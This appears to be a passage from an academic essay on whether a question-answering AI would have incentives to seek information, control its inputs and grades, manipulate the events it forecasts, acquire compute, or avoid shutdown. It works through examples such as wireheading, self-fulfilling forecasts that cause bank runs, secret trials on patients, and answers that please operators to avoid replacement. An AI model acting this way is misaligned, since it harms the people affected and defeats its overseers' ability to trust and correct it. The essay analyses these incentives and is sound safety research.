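On many questions, a system would gain little or nothing from another observation. It gains nothing if it already has the answer in its data or can calculate it. Even perfect information can't raise expected accuracy by more than the system's current chance of being wrong. That is 0.30 points in the example above, and would be 0.01 if the system were already 99 percent sure. A system that knows a great deal may therefore have less reason to investigate an ordinary question than one that knows little, although hard questions would still give it plenty of reason.

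An experiment can also lose a system more points than it gains. Suppose running one takes five points off the system's score and would raise its accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72 on later questions of the same kind. The system would have to answer 250 such questions to recover the five points. A system with a myopic objective would have no reason to run the experiment, and neither would one that expects to answer only 100 more questions. A six-month trial of the pill also can't improve an answer due this afternoon.

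There are usually several ways to get useful information. A system that wants to know whether the pill works could search the medical literature, ask the clinic to record how severe each case is, or recommend a trial and leave the decision to the doctors. None of these involves taking control of other people's treatment. A system with more influence might instead take that control by arranging for some patients to go without the pill and not telling them.

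Good's theorem applies equally to a trial with the patients' consent and one without it, as long as both are equally informative and neither uses up anything the agent values. An objective that counts only correct answers leaves out harm to the patients, so that harm would count against a secret trial only indirectly, for instance if the doctors found out and stopped sending data. Tarsney treats information as a way for an agent to increase its power, but here power over the patients would be a way to get information. For a system that can only return text, the direct way to get the trial is to tell the doctors, truthfully, that their records can't settle the question and that a trial could.

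## Control over inputs and over the events being predicted

The second claim is that a question-answering AI would score better if it controlled its inputs, which are the questions it receives, its observations of the world and the grades for its answers. Control over the questions falls under the claim about easy questions, so the inputs to consider here are observations and grades. The system may also be able to influence the events it has to predict, because people read its predictions and act on them.

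### Predicting a camera's images

The usual example, from the forum discussion mentioned earlier, is a system that has to predict the next image from a camera. Suppose the camera overlooks a busy street. Nobody can predict exactly where every pedestrian will be, so even an excellent system will make mistakes. If the system could take over the camera and make it show only black, it could predict "black" every time and get the highest possible score, though it would no longer be observing the street.

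In the forum's version, the system would also have reason to defend this arrangement against anyone who might repair the camera, even by killing everyone. The strength of that reason depends on the objective. Suppose the system predicts 70 percent of images correctly while the camera works and all of them once it shows only black. If only the present image counts, taking over the camera raises the expected score by 0.30 points, and defending it afterwards adds nothing. If the objective is the total score over the next million images, taking over adds up to 300,000 points. A precaution that lowers the chance of a repair from 1 percent to zero then adds up to 3,000 more, so the system would have reason to take it unless doing so lost more points than that.

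The camera in this example both supplies the system's evidence and determines whether each prediction was right. The incentives are very different when separate devices do these two things. Everitt and colleagues distinguish incentives for information from incentives for direct control, using the example of a program that recommends how much a person should eat based on the step count from a fitness tracker. The program has an incentive for information because better tracker software would give it a more accurate step count. More exercise would improve the person's fitness, which the program's score measures, so it also has an incentive for direct control.

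The river forecaster could have both kinds of incentive. An upstream gauge helps only if its readings are accurate, so the forecaster has reason to keep that gauge working well. But it could benefit from a fault in the gauge used to grade its forecasts. If that gauge jams at 2.0 meters, the forecaster can predict 2.0 meters every day and get a perfect score while the river floods the town. In general, a system that can control its evidence has reason to make its inputs more informative, which its operators would usually welcome. But if it can control whatever determines which answer is scored as correct, it has reason to make that predictable, even if its answers become useless.

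### Tampering with the grade

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a very capable agent that learns its goal from what it observes would try to control the signal it receives about how well it is doing. Suppose people send such an agent a 1 after each correct answer and a 0 after each wrong one. After a thousand answers, everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its goal is to answer correctly and the hypothesis that its goal is to receive a 1.

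The system could test these hypotheses by causing a 1 to arrive after a wrong answer. The first hypothesis implies that this 1 is worthless, but the system cannot observe its worth separately. It observes only the 1, as the second hypothesis predicts. As Cohen and colleagues put it, no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people. An agent that reaches this conclusion has reason to take over the signal, a behavior sometimes called *wireheading* in writing on AI.

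The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person would.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It does not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is what counts.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough different actions available can probably manage it.
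6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions concern whether the agent would try to control the signal, and the last two concern whether it would succeed. Several of them fit a question-answering AI poorly. A system with a myopic objective has a strong reason to avoid a test that requires a wrong answer, because that answer is the only one that counts. The fifth assumption is doubtful for a system that can only return a number. The third may fail for a system with a narrow job. If an agent has only ever played chess, "the world is a chessboard" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that describes a computer and the memory cell that records who won. The same is probably true of a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

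Critics on forums discussing the paper accept that a capable agent would think of the second hypothesis but doubt that it would act on it. A monk, for example, may realize that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because it would change what the monk cares about. A defender of the argument replies that some tasks require an agent to find out what produces reward. If it has to play each of many unfamiliar video games 50 times, it needs the first few rounds to learn what earns points. Its behavior would be the same whatever deeper reason it might have for pursuing points.

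I think the reply works for agents that keep learning from their rewards while in use. It doesn't apply to a system that people train on finished examples and then leave unchanged. Such a system receives no grades after training, so it has nothing left to test.

In an article for The Decoder, the researchers drew a much stronger conclusion, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. One critic objected that the six assumptions imply only that the agent would interfere with the reward, and that a catastrophe needs further premises. The camera example suggests two possible premises, that the objective counts rewards far into the future and that the benefits of each further precaution outweigh its drawbacks.

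### The question-answerer's diagram

A system with no access to its camera or its grades may still influence the events it has to predict. The diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use to find incentives, called *causal influence diagrams*, show how. For a question-answering AI, the diagram has four nodes, and its main line is

question → answer → state of the world → reward.

The first arrow means that the system sees the question before it answers. The second is there because people act on the answer, and the third because the state of the world helps determine whether the answer was correct. The question and the answer also have arrows to the reward, because a grader has to compare them.

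Under the definition of an intervention incentive, the last arrow is enough to make an incentive to influence the world possible, even if the system has no means of doing so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) regard that as a shortcoming in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. For example, a chess program always has an intervention incentive to influence whether its opponent immediately resigns, even if it has no way to do so. Their own term, *control incentive*, also requires the ability to influence the thing in question, like the instrumental control incentive described earlier. The diagram must contain a path from the system's decision, through the thing it would influence, to the score.

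A question-answering AI has a way to influence the events it predicts as long as people act on its answers before the outcome is known. *Counterfactual oracles*, which are graded only on answers that nobody read in time to act on, are a proposal for removing it.

To find out which outcome the incentive favors, we need a scoring rule and some numbers.

### A forecast that makes itself true

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the announced probability and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 means that it didn't. It measures error, so lower is better. If a forecaster announces probability p and the true probability is q, the expected loss is

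(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, q. The second is the loss that remains even when the forecast equals q, because the event is still uncertain. It is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and zero for a certain one. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, by reporting q truthfully. If the forecast can affect q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the event more predictable.

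Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if the announced risk of failure is below one half, and the bank then fails with probability 0.10. If the announced risk is one half or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.98. A forecaster could truthfully announce either 0.10 or 0.98. The forecaster's expected loss is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 in the first case and 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, in the second. A consequentialist forecaster that knows all this will announce 0.98, which causes the run.

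This forecaster has not lied, and an auditor who compared its forecasts with the outcomes would find an excellent record, better than that of a forecaster who kept the customers calm. A myopic objective wouldn't help, because the whole episode takes place within one question. Other common scoring rules also favor announcing 0.98. The expected logarithmic score is −0.14 bits for announcing 0.98 and −0.47 bits for announcing 0.10, and the expected accuracy of a yes-or-no answer is 0.98 and 0.90, respectively.

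The forecaster's preference for the run depends on the numbers in this example. If a panic made the bank fail with a probability of only 0.80, the alarming forecast would have an expected loss of 0.16, and the forecaster would do better to keep people calm. Designers could also add a bonus of one point whenever the bank survives. The rule would remain proper, because a forecast that can't affect the outcome can't affect the bonus either. If the loss is subtracted from the bonus, the calm forecast would have an expected score of 0.81 and the alarming one almost zero. But designers would have to know in advance which outcome they preferred, and the bonus would give the forecaster a direct stake in that outcome.

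### When the best-scoring forecast is false

In the bank example, the forecaster chooses between two true statements. When the chance of an event changes more gradually with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast may be false. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.1 + 0.6p when the forecaster announces p. The only forecast that is true once announced is 0.25, since 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Its expected Brier loss is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the forecaster instead announces 0, calling the event impossible, the true chance is 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.1, the lowest of any forecast.

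This table compares two scoring rules and two degrees of influence. In every row, 0.25 is the only true forecast.

| Chance of the event when the forecast is p | Scoring rule | Best-scoring forecast | True chance after that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.2p | Brier | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 + 0.2p | Logarithmic | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 + 0.6p | Brier | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 + 0.6p | Logarithmic | 0.05 | 0.13 |

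The logarithmic rule does better here, partly because it gives a forecaster an infinite penalty if an event it called impossible happens, but it doesn't make the forecaster honest.

Suppose the forecaster in the third row starts at the true forecast of 0.25 and lowers it to 0.24. The true chance falls to 0.244, so the forecast is off by 0.004 and the penalty is 0.004 squared, or 0.000016. The event has also become more predictable, which reduces the loss by about 0.003, nearly 200 times the penalty. A small departure from the truth adds little penalty because the error is squared, while the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to the size of the departure.

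Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this is the normal case. A *performative* prediction influences its own outcome, and a *fixed point* is a forecast that is true once announced. Their theorem concerns a forecaster that maximizes its expected score and knows how its forecast affects the probabilities. If the effect of the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 has the best expected score. This holds for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. A rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast has the best expected score when forecasts have no influence.

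The bank with two levels of risk is an exception, because a small change in the forecast usually has no effect on the customers. Oesterheld and colleagues use a smoother bank example in which forecasts of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90 would each be accurate if announced. Under the Brier score, 0.10 and 0.90 each have an expected loss of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain has a lower expected loss, about 0.05, although the true chance of a run is then about 0.95. The best-scoring forecast therefore makes a run very likely and still overstates its probability.

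For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the error in such a forecast is at most half the slope, where the slope is the change in the true chance per unit change in the forecast. If moving a forecast from 0 to 1 changes the chance of rain by one percentage point, the error is at most half a percentage point. Designers who know a limit on the slope can make the error for yes-or-no events as small as they like with a special scoring rule. But under such a rule, the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible effect of the forecast within a given limit.

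They also simulated events with five possible outcomes. They drew 1,000 random linear rules for how a forecast changes the outcome probabilities, and dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.100. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven gives about the same distance. The distance was below about 0.04 in a quarter of the runs and above about 0.14 in another quarter.

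The simulation shows that large errors don't require a carefully chosen example. Its numbers aren't estimates for real forecasts, though, because the random rules gave the forecaster far more influence than most forecasts have. Under those rules, announcing a different outcome as certain could lead to completely different probabilities.

Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown in a separate model that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions. The model also includes audits, and the paper constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages this manipulation.

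### When no forecast is true

Announcing a forecast can make it false. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which officials order social distancing if the announced chance of many infections is above 0.5. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. No forecast can be accurate, because the outbreak has no chance of happening if the forecast is above 0.5 and is certain otherwise. The forecaster gets the best Brier score by announcing exactly 0.5, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger distancing, so the outbreak happens.

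The forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting what would happen under each policy. For example, a forecast that infections will be high without distancing and low with it can be true whatever officials do after reading it. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast of this kind always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy and nothing else influences both the policy and the outcome. Climate scientists make similar forecasts when they predict temperatures for several levels of pollution.

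Even when a correct forecast exists, another forecast may score better. Suppose a doctor will choose whichever of two drugs has the higher forecast recovery rate. The true rates are 60 percent for drug A and 10 percent for drug B. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the forecaster reports B honestly but says that A never works, the doctor chooses B, and the expected loss is only 0.09. The doctor never tries A, so the lie goes undetected. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary proper scoring rules don't guarantee correct conditional forecasts. They offer some special rules that do under further conditions, including one that ties the forecaster's score to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker.

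### A forecaster that ignores its own influence

All these results assume a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. A simulation on an AI safety forum drops that assumption. On each turn, the forecaster announced a number between −5 and 5, and the simulation produced an outcome that depended partly on the announcement. The loss was the squared difference between the two. Two announcements, −2 and 4, were fixed points, meaning they matched the average outcome they produced. Outcomes varied more around 4, so the expected loss was 16 there and 1 at −2.

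The simplest forecaster started with a random number and then predicted the average of the outcomes so far. It had no model of its own influence. In 1,000 runs of 10,000 turns each, 69.3 percent converged to the fixed point at 4. The other 30.7 percent got stuck at the lower limit of −5, where the loss was 9. No run settled at −2. In both groups, the average loss was higher at the end of the run than early on. The forecaster influenced the outcomes throughout but did not steer them toward a lower loss.

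Other forecasters in the same simulation tried every permitted announcement and kept whichever had worked best. With 11 whole numbers to choose from, they settled on −2 or −3 about equally often, with a loss of about 1. With 101 numbers to choose from, the forecaster found 2.5, which the designer had included to represent hacking the setup or tricking a person. Announcing 2.5 gave a loss of zero, and the forecaster announced it from then on, without needing to understand why it worked.

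The designer drew the curve and chose where to place the cheat, so the percentages don't measure how often real systems would behave this way. But they show that two forecasters with the same loss function can reach very different outcomes, depending on whether their method compares the results of different announcements.

Oesterheld and colleagues have a more favorable result for some forecasters that ignore their own influence. Under suitable conditions, a forecaster will settle on a true forecast if it repeatedly adjusts its forecast to match the latest outcome probabilities, treating those probabilities as fixed each time. In the earlier example, where the chance is 0.1 + 0.6p, a forecaster that starts at 0.90 would move to 0.64, then 0.48, then 0.39, and so on toward 0.25. It would never move to 0, although a forecast of 0 has a lower expected loss.

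If several forecasts would be true, the starting point can determine which one the forecaster reaches. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0.20 will settle on 0.10, and one that starts at 0.60 will settle on 0.98. The second forecaster causes a bank run even though it has no tendency to seek one. An operator who wants to prevent runs therefore has to consider the effects of the forecasts, even if the system doesn't take them into account.

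### Questions where influence gains nothing

For many questions, such as the product of two numbers or the year of a battle, the system can't improve its score by influencing the facts it is asked about. The diagram for these questions has no arrow from the answer to the relevant part of the world. The system might still gain by influencing the grade. A historian may mark a persuasive but wrong answer as correct, and the grade for a question about the past may depend on a laboratory test that no one has run yet. The system has much less opportunity to gain points this way if a computer checks the answers, as with formal mathematical proofs, provided that the system can't interfere with the checker.

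The arrow is also missing if nobody acts on the answer before the outcome is known. An astronomer's forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the eclipse, however many people read it. A forecast of tomorrow's traffic affects the traffic only if drivers see it and change their plans. An answer's influence can therefore differ greatly between two questions to the same system. It also depends on what the answer contains, because a number with a page of alarming reasons can affect what people do more than the number alone.

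## Computing power and power in general

With more computing power, or *compute*, a system can make several attempts at a question and compare the results. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and each attempt is right 60 percent of the time. Suppose the attempts are also independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. If the system makes three attempts and gives the majority answer, it is right when all three attempts are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Its accuracy therefore rises from 60 percent to 64.8 percent.

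| Attempts | Accuracy, independent attempts | Gain per added attempt | Accuracy, repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | – | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.024 | 0.672 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.013 | 0.741 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.0025 | 0.750 |
| 201 | 0.998 | 0.0002 | 0.750 |

The benefit of each added attempt falls quickly. Going from one attempt to three adds about 0.024 per attempt, and going from 101 to 201 adds less than a hundredth as much per attempt.

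The last column describes a different system that is also right 60 percent of the time on a single attempt. On a quarter of the questions, it makes the same mistake every time. On the others, each attempt has an independent 80 percent chance of being right. Voting removes the occasional mistakes but not the repeated ones, so accuracy can't rise above 75 percent. Real systems probably fall somewhere between the two columns, since one program's attempts all rely on the same training and will often contain the same mistakes.

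Voting can even reduce accuracy. If each attempt at a particular question is right only 40 percent of the time, a vote of 101 attempts is right about 2 percent of the time.

Compute helps much more when the system can check its answers. If it has a program that recognizes a correct proof, it needs only one correct attempt. Three independent attempts that each succeed 60 percent of the time then produce a correct proof with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, compared with 0.648 for a majority vote. But compute can't replace missing information. The system in the clinic example couldn't determine whether the pill works, however much compute it had.

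### Endless checking

Bostrom used the example of the 32 paperclips to argue that a machine that is never completely certain can always use more compute for checking. The same is true in the voting example, where the chance of a wrong answer is about 2 in 100 with 101 independent attempts, about 2 in 1,000 with 201 and about 2 in 10,000 with 301, but never zero. If extra attempts have no downside for the system, it always does better to make more of them.

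A small penalty for each attempt changes this. If the penalty is 0.005 points, the system's expected score is highest at 23 attempts, where its accuracy is about 0.84. At 101 attempts, its expected score is only about 0.47, lower than with a single attempt. Even if the penalty were 50 times smaller, the best number of attempts would be only 167.

Harder questions need more attempts. If each attempt were right only 51 percent of the time, reaching 98 percent accuracy would take more than 10,000 attempts. Deducting 0.0001 points for each would take away more than the one point earned for a correct answer.

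The penalty for using compute works only if it is part of the system's score. An electricity bill that the operators pay gives the system no reason to use less compute. The penalty also has to cover all the compute the system uses, because a penalty for using only its own computers would give it an incentive to move the work to someone else's.

A deadline has a more mixed effect. If only the present question counts, the deadline rules out slow plans, such as building a data center to answer a question due in ten minutes. But it makes any extra processors within reach more valuable, because the system can use them to run many attempts at once.

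Designers could instead let the system stop once its answer is good enough. With a threshold of 0.90, the voting system would stop at 41 attempts. The threshold has to apply to the system's confidence, because a limit of one point per question doesn't stop the system from trying to become surer of earning that point.

*Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, links the demand for resources to open-ended preferences that an AI could never fully satisfy. It also predicts that a superintelligent AI would prefer plans with a higher chance of success, whatever its goals. If so, even a system with only one question to answer would have some use for more compute.

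Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that setting a threshold for a good enough plan would make a powerful system safe. A system that has such a plan needs no more compute, but a plan that takes far more than it needs also passes the threshold, as does building another powerful agent to pursue the goal without limit. A penalty for using compute would favor the modest plan if it covered everything the other plans would use.

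### Taking resources from places an agent ignores

Compute is one kind of power, in the broad sense of the ability to bring about what one wants. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with very different goals would seek power. The agents in their proofs choose actions that can change what they are able to do later. A question-answering system's only actions are its answers, so the proofs apply to it only to the extent that its answers can change what it is able to do later.

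Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions are available. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total.

The theorems concern what the paper calls a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that replaces any resources it uses and produces new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but eventually return more. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most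 it could lose in the region.

The paper illustrates this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins the bit and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in any region it doesn't value.

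For a question-answering system, the theorem applies only if some answer works as a cheap lunch, as in the earlier case of the persuasive answer that brings in hardware. If no answer can bring in resources, or if they would arrive too late to be useful, the system has no reason under the theorem to seek them. In the model, an agent will also trade and cooperate for as long as this yields more than force. A system that can only write cannot use force, so it can only choose between honest and dishonest ways of getting people to provide what it wants.

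A more basic limitation of the model is that its agent always finds the best plan, however hard the problem, so it doesn't need compute to help it think. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that an incentive to acquire computing power might appear only in a model of agents with limited reasoning. Their own model can represent compute crudely, for instance as a resource that lets the agent act every turn instead of once every hundred turns. But it doesn't describe a system that gets more questions right by thinking for longer. The voting example comes closer to describing such a system.

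In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts the theorems but finds them unsurprising, because an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly. Designers choose how much an agent values each region, and he sees no reason to expect them to assign a low value to the region where people live. If they assigned it a high value, the agent would move resources into it.

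The toy universe suggests a partial reply. An agent that values a region highly still turns as many of its bits as it can into 1s, whether or not the inhabitants like 1s, so designers have to get the agent to value the right things about the region. For a question-answering system that maximizes accuracy alone, the other regions have no value of their own, so Thorstad's solution would require adding something to its objective. Designers may well be able to do that.

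### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s by

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V(s) is the best total reward the agent can get from s onward, and E is the average over many possible ways of assigning rewards to states. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

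If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. A state from which the agent can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

The main result rests on a counting argument. Suppose an agent can stop in state A, or continue and then choose between B and C. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. In four, the highest reward is at B or C, so continuing is optimal twice as often as stopping. If continuing led to a choice among 99 states instead of two, it would be optimal for 99 percent of assignments.

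Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if one action leads to a copy of every option that a second action leads to, plus further options, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single state, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. The theorems describe optimal behavior, and the paper leaves it to later work to extend them to the behavior that training actually produces.

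The theorem matters for a question-answering system only if some answers leave the system with more options than others. If the operators send the next question regardless of what the system answers, no answer has this advantage. But if they replace the system after an answer they dislike, an answer they like leaves it with more options. The system might then have reason to please its operators even when that makes its answers less accurate.

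The theorem is most useful when we don't know which reward function an agent has, but we know at least that this system's reward depends on correct answers. The theorem also allows exceptions, and a question-answering system can be one of them. For example, a system that maximizes its average score may do best by stopping. In that case, calculating what the objective favors is more informative than counting all the objectives the system might have had.

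Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we divide the world into states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Defenders could reply that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same, but then they would be relying on what the agent values rather than on the number of states. If they instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then providing one would be a simple way to make agents safe.

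The reply based on values seems right for a question-answering system. Counting sheep earns no points for accuracy, so a system that maximizes its total score gains nothing by entering Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contains. This preserves the prediction that such a system would choose to keep running, but the prediction now follows from the system's objective and doesn't need the theorem.

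Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents which care almost as much about later rewards as earlier ones would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### What an agent would risk for more power

An agent that would accept more power as a gift may not be willing to give anything up for it. Tarsney tries to connect the willingness to accept power with the willingness to sacrifice for it. His agent maximizes expected utility in a series of choices and chance events that end in one of several outcomes. He assumes that we know nothing about its goals except that it prefers some outcomes to others, so every way of assigning its utilities to the outcomes is equally likely.

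In this model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes. If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, the first option can't be worse. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, and Tarsney treats free information as one case of his result. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose the option with more power. If that option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests money, energy and compute as resources that might have this effect, though he says treating them this way takes "quite a bit of idealization".

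In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow considers results of this kind true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful to have, but so is a free supply of birthday candles. Gallow concludes that the usefulness of power that requires no sacrifice tells us little about what an agent will do. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow won't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

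Tarsney replies that his result also has consequences for power that the agent must give something up to get. If more power has a strictly higher expected utility, the agent will accept a small enough risk to get it. This is correct, but it leaves open how much risk the agent would accept.

In the voting example, suppose the independent version of the system has enough compute for one attempt and could try to get enough for 101. If the operators notice, they give it zero for the question. If the probability of being noticed is p, trying has an expected score of (1 − p) × 0.979, which is higher than the 0.60 it would otherwise expect as long as p is below about 0.39. If the system already had 101 attempts and could try for 201, it would accept a risk of only about 2 percent. More compute would help in both cases, but the second system has much less reason to risk being noticed.

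The limit also depends on what the operators do when they notice. If a system maximizes its total score and expects to earn another 900 points, being shut down would lose it those points. A small gain on the present question would therefore justify only a tiny risk of being noticed, though a permanent improvement could justify a larger one.

Tarsney thinks we can't always rank options by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. If the agent only wants to avoid one outcome, the first ability is better, because it avoids that outcome with certainty rather than with a chance of 5/6. If the agent wants only one outcome, the second is better, because it gives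 a chance of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know.

A system that can only choose among answers has little power in this sense unless people act on what it writes. Extra compute gives it more answers to choose from, since it can still give its earlier answer or give a better one. The theorem can't settle whether it would prefer compute or a better source of data, which depends on its questions.

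Having this kind of power also doesn't have to take anything away from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering pizza, and all of them would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Likewise, a system that uses idle computers overnight may take nothing from anyone, although on a busy network each hour it uses makes someone else wait an hour.

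### An agent with random desires

Gallow examines the same question through an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to prefer some than others, and it is slightly biased toward options that leave less to chance. When Sia makes a series of choices, it also tends to keep its present desires and to prefer options that lead to further choices.

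Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, technology or resources. A preference for further choices can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. If Sia committed to a complete plan at the start, it would, all else equal, be much more likely than not to play at least once, because many more plans begin that way. Gallow also stresses that a bias toward an option doesn't make it likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

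Probably the best objection, raised by a commenter on the draft, is that Gallow's result about equal chances compares two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about how most good plans begin. The best plan for almost every goal could start by improving technology, even if any given plan that starts this way is no more likely to beat a given rival than to lose to it.

Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a number line and has ten turns to get as close as it can to a target. On each turn, it can move one space either way or stay where it is. It can also spend the first turn getting an engine, which lets it move ten spaces at a time instead of one. Without the engine, it can reach any whole number from −10 to 10. With it, the agent can reach the multiples of ten from −90 to 90. If the target is equally likely to be any whole number from −90 to 90, the engine gives a better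 result for 150 of the 181 targets and a worse one for 18. But a single journey to 50 with the engine is no more likely to end at the target than a single journey to 7 without it.

In reply to an earlier version of the objection, Gallow said that two biases work in opposite directions. Early improvements make more plans available, but they can also make the results less predictable, and Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger. The commenter then suggested an environment with no chance events and the same number of actions with or without the improvements, which removes both biases. The number line also meets these conditions, and the engine is still usually worth having there.

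The example works because the agent cares only about where it ends up. Gallow also allows Sia to care about how it gets there, so a Sia that enjoys calculating pi might not want to interrupt its work to collect more computers. Allowing for such desires is reasonable when we know nothing about what an agent wants, but it doesn't fit a system whose score depends only on whether its answers are correct. Every route to a correct answer earns that system the same score, apart from any penalties the designers have added. Gallow's results are therefore less reassuring about a system that really maximizes accuracy than about an agent with random desires.

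The commenter's objection, however, applies only if the system can take an early step that improves its later ones. A system that gives one complete answer and then stops has no such step. If it can run programs or search the web before answering, it could use its first action to get more compute. A system that maximizes its total score over many questions could also use its answers to get more compute. In Gallow's example, a Sia that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources, because that would delay the milk. A system that must answer at once likewise has no time to prepare.

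### How little the system would have to care about people

Even an agent with good reason to seek more compute may have other reasons to hold back. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad considers the argument that AI systems will probably end up with the wrong goals and will therefore seek power on a catastrophic scale. He replies that goals can be wrong to very different degrees. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but nobody would need to fear it. The catastrophic conclusion requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of taking power from people, or that values something else enough to outweigh this harm.

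A system that cares only about accuracy meets that condition by definition. Thorstad doubts that developers will build anything so crude. He accepts that some systems have learned to exploit badly chosen rewards. One earned points for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. But he argues that language models understand instructions much better than those systems did. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research, the model refused and said that its aim would be to save lives.

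This is good evidence that the model could recognize an unacceptable plan, and a program that looked only for the fastest cure might not have objected. It's weaker evidence about what the model would do, because the conversation gave it no chance to act and no reward for choosing the harmful plan. Thorstad himself notes that a system with harmful aims would have reason to hide them. A similar test for compute would have to give a system a real chance to take more compute than its operators allowed, on questions where the extra compute would raise its score.

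## A narrow and easy range of questions

The fourth claim is that a question-answering AI would score better if people asked it a narrower and easier range of questions. Yudkowsky's extreme example, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, is a universe tiled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get fast answers that take few resources to produce. He also imagines an AI that pursues happiness by building huge numbers of tiny agents, each with a counter that registers great happiness. In both cases, the objective leaves open what counts as a user or a happy person, so the AI can satisfy it with whatever fits the definition and takes the fewest resources to make.

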